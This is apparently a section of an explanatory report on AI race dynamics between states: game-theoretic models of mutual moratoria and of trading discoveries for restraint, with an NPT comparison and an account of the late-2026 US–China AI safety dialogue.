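An agreement between states would also bind the foreign rival. Roussel and colleagues model two states that each choose to pause or race. A state gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − W if its rival wins safely, and −C if there is a catastrophe. W, the winner's advantage, plays the same role as enmity in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

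If two equally capable states both pause, each has a 50% chance of winning, and the winner's system is safe. A state that races while the other pauses raises its chance to 82%, so it owes 39% of its victories to racing. Every victory it wins by racing also carries a 15% risk of turning a gain of 1 into a loss of C. It is therefore better off pausing, given that its rival pauses, if

0.15 · (1 + C) ≥ 0.39 · W.

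If the rival races, a pausing state wins only 18% of the time, so C has to be much higher before pausing is worthwhile. The formulas give these results for equally capable states:

| Winner's advantage (W) | Both can pause if C is at least | Each pauses whatever the other does if C is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 3.9 |

Above the higher limit, a moratorium needs no treaty or inspectors, because neither state wants to race. Between the limits, each state has to trust the other to pause, and inspections could create that trust. Sharing the benefits of a safe system would reduce W and so lower both limits.

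Uncertainty about who will win also helps. Roussel and colleagues plot two levels of technological uncertainty. At the higher level, the limits for W = 1 fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 2.2, because racing raises a state's chance of winning to only 68%. Emery-Xu and colleagues likewise find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely.

A capability gap makes the leader more willing to pause and the laggard more willing to race. At the lower level of uncertainty and with W = 1, these effects balance when the leader would win 79% of the time if both made the same choice. At that gap, a mutual pause is the only equilibrium once C exceeds about 3.1, compared with 8.9 for equally capable states. If the leader were almost certain to win, C would have to exceed about 4.2 to stop the laggard from racing.

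The model leaves out the main drawback of a real moratorium, which is delay. When both states pause, one of them still wins safely and at once, so patience doesn't affect their choice. Suppose instead that a mutual pause postponed the breakthrough by ten years, while a state that raced could get it immediately. With W = 1 and a discount rate of 3% a year, C would have to be at least 2.6, rather than 1.6, for two equal states to pause. At 10% a year, it would have to be at least 4.2. Impatient governments would therefore have to fear a catastrophe much more before they agreed to pause.

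Roussel and colleagues note that domestic politics can favour the short term, so a government facing an election within four years may race even if a pause would serve the country better over a longer period. They also expect adding states would make a moratorium harder to sustain.

### Trading knowledge for restraint

States could also agree that only one of them will pursue the most powerful technology. Stafford and Trager propose that the lagging state stop pursuing it in return for some of the leader's other discoveries.

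In their model, a state that does research bears a cost of 1 per period and sometimes makes a discovery. Each discovery brings a benefit in every later period. The states split this benefit equally if both have the discovery, and otherwise the one that has it gets the whole benefit. Research can also cause accidents that hurt both states. At some unknown point, a discovery turns out to be transformative AI, which ends the race and brings the winner a lasting benefit and the loser a lasting cost.

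Under the deal, the leader shares one older discovery with the laggard each time it makes a new one, which keeps the gap between them constant. The laggard saves the cost of research, and both states suffer fewer accidents because only one of them is experimenting.

The laggard may reject the deal if the gap is too small, and the leader may reject it if the gap is too large. But if accidents are harmful enough relative to the benefits of ordinary discoveries, the leader will share even with a distant laggard to stop it from experimenting. If ordinary discoveries bring very little benefit, a distant laggard drops out without an offer.

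Higher stakes can make the deal possible. In the earlier example, where the states can agree only at a gap of two discoveries, losing the race lowers a state's payoff by 4 per period. If losing lowered it by only 1, the laggard would accept a deal at any gap, but the leader would never offer one because it has too little to lose.

Stafford and Trager do not vary the discount factor δ in their examples. A simplified version, which is not theirs, shows what patience might do. Suppose the deal is worth 1 per period more to the laggard than racing, and sharing costs the leader 0.4 per period after allowing for the accidents it prevents. The breakthrough has a 5% chance of arriving in each period whether or not the states race. Winning instead of losing is worth 5 in every later period, and the laggard would win a race with probability w. Both states keep the deal if

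0.4 ≤ 0.25w · δ/(1 − δ) ≤ 1.

The middle term is what the laggard expects to gain, and the leader to lose, from one more period of racing for the breakthrough.

| Discount factor δ | Laggard's chance of winning a race for which the deal holds |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 18% to 44% |
| 0.95 | 8% to 21% |
| 0.98 | 3% to 8% |

More patient developers give more weight to a lasting prize, which makes the leader more eager to avoid a race and the laggard more eager to enter one. A laggard with a 30% chance of winning would keep the deal at δ = 0.90 but break it at 0.95. A laggard with a 10% chance would keep the deal at both values, but the leader would stop sharing at 0.90. Greater patience on both sides therefore favours deals with laggards that are further behind.

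The deal does not require each state to see everything the other does. Stafford and Trager model a laggard that can research in secret and find that the deal can still hold if the breakthrough is far off or accidents are likely enough to expose the cheating. In another version, the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries, so the leader shares one on fixed dates. This can also work, but it may collapse if the leader is unlucky and runs out of discoveries to share.

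Their historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The first American and Soviet drafts only banned the spread of nuclear weapons. States without them objected to the unequal terms, and several were technically close to building a bomb. The final treaty of 1968 promised help with peaceful nuclear technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency provides some of that help and checks for weapons programmes.

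The evidence for this reading is mixed. Stafford and Trager cite the historian Dane Swango, who argues that the United States was not committed to giving such help when it backed the treaty. They also cite studies that found that states receiving civilian nuclear assistance were more likely to seek weapons, although one of those studies found that joining the treaty made a weapons programme less likely. The same problem could be worse for AI, because techniques that improve useful systems often improve dangerous ones too. And nuclear weapons already existed when states negotiated the treaty, so everyone knew what they were giving up.

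### The US–China dialogue

In September 2026, President Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel to communicate about AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that they also agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November.

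Bessent described its purpose on 10 November, as reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents.

Sharing test methods could help even if neither country slows down on purpose. In the two-developer example, raising the fixed rival's safety level from 0.3 to 0.4 would increase the chance of a safe outcome from 34% to 42% without any law. A government could also then set a standard as high as 0.85 without doing harm, up from 0.7. This differs from the bargain Stafford and Trager propose, because neither side would give up any research in return. Neither country would learn from an incident channel how fast the other was moving.

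Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), a Chinese state media report, Xi called for more coordination on AI safety risks and said the technology must always remain under human control. Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed that AI should never launch a major military operation without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance.

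The United States and China kept competing around the time of the meeting. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected to the new American rules on renting chips, which had come out three days earlier. At the Shenzhen summit, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. He and Xi planned to meet again in Miami in mid-December, but nothing they had announced by late November would limit how fast either country develops AI.
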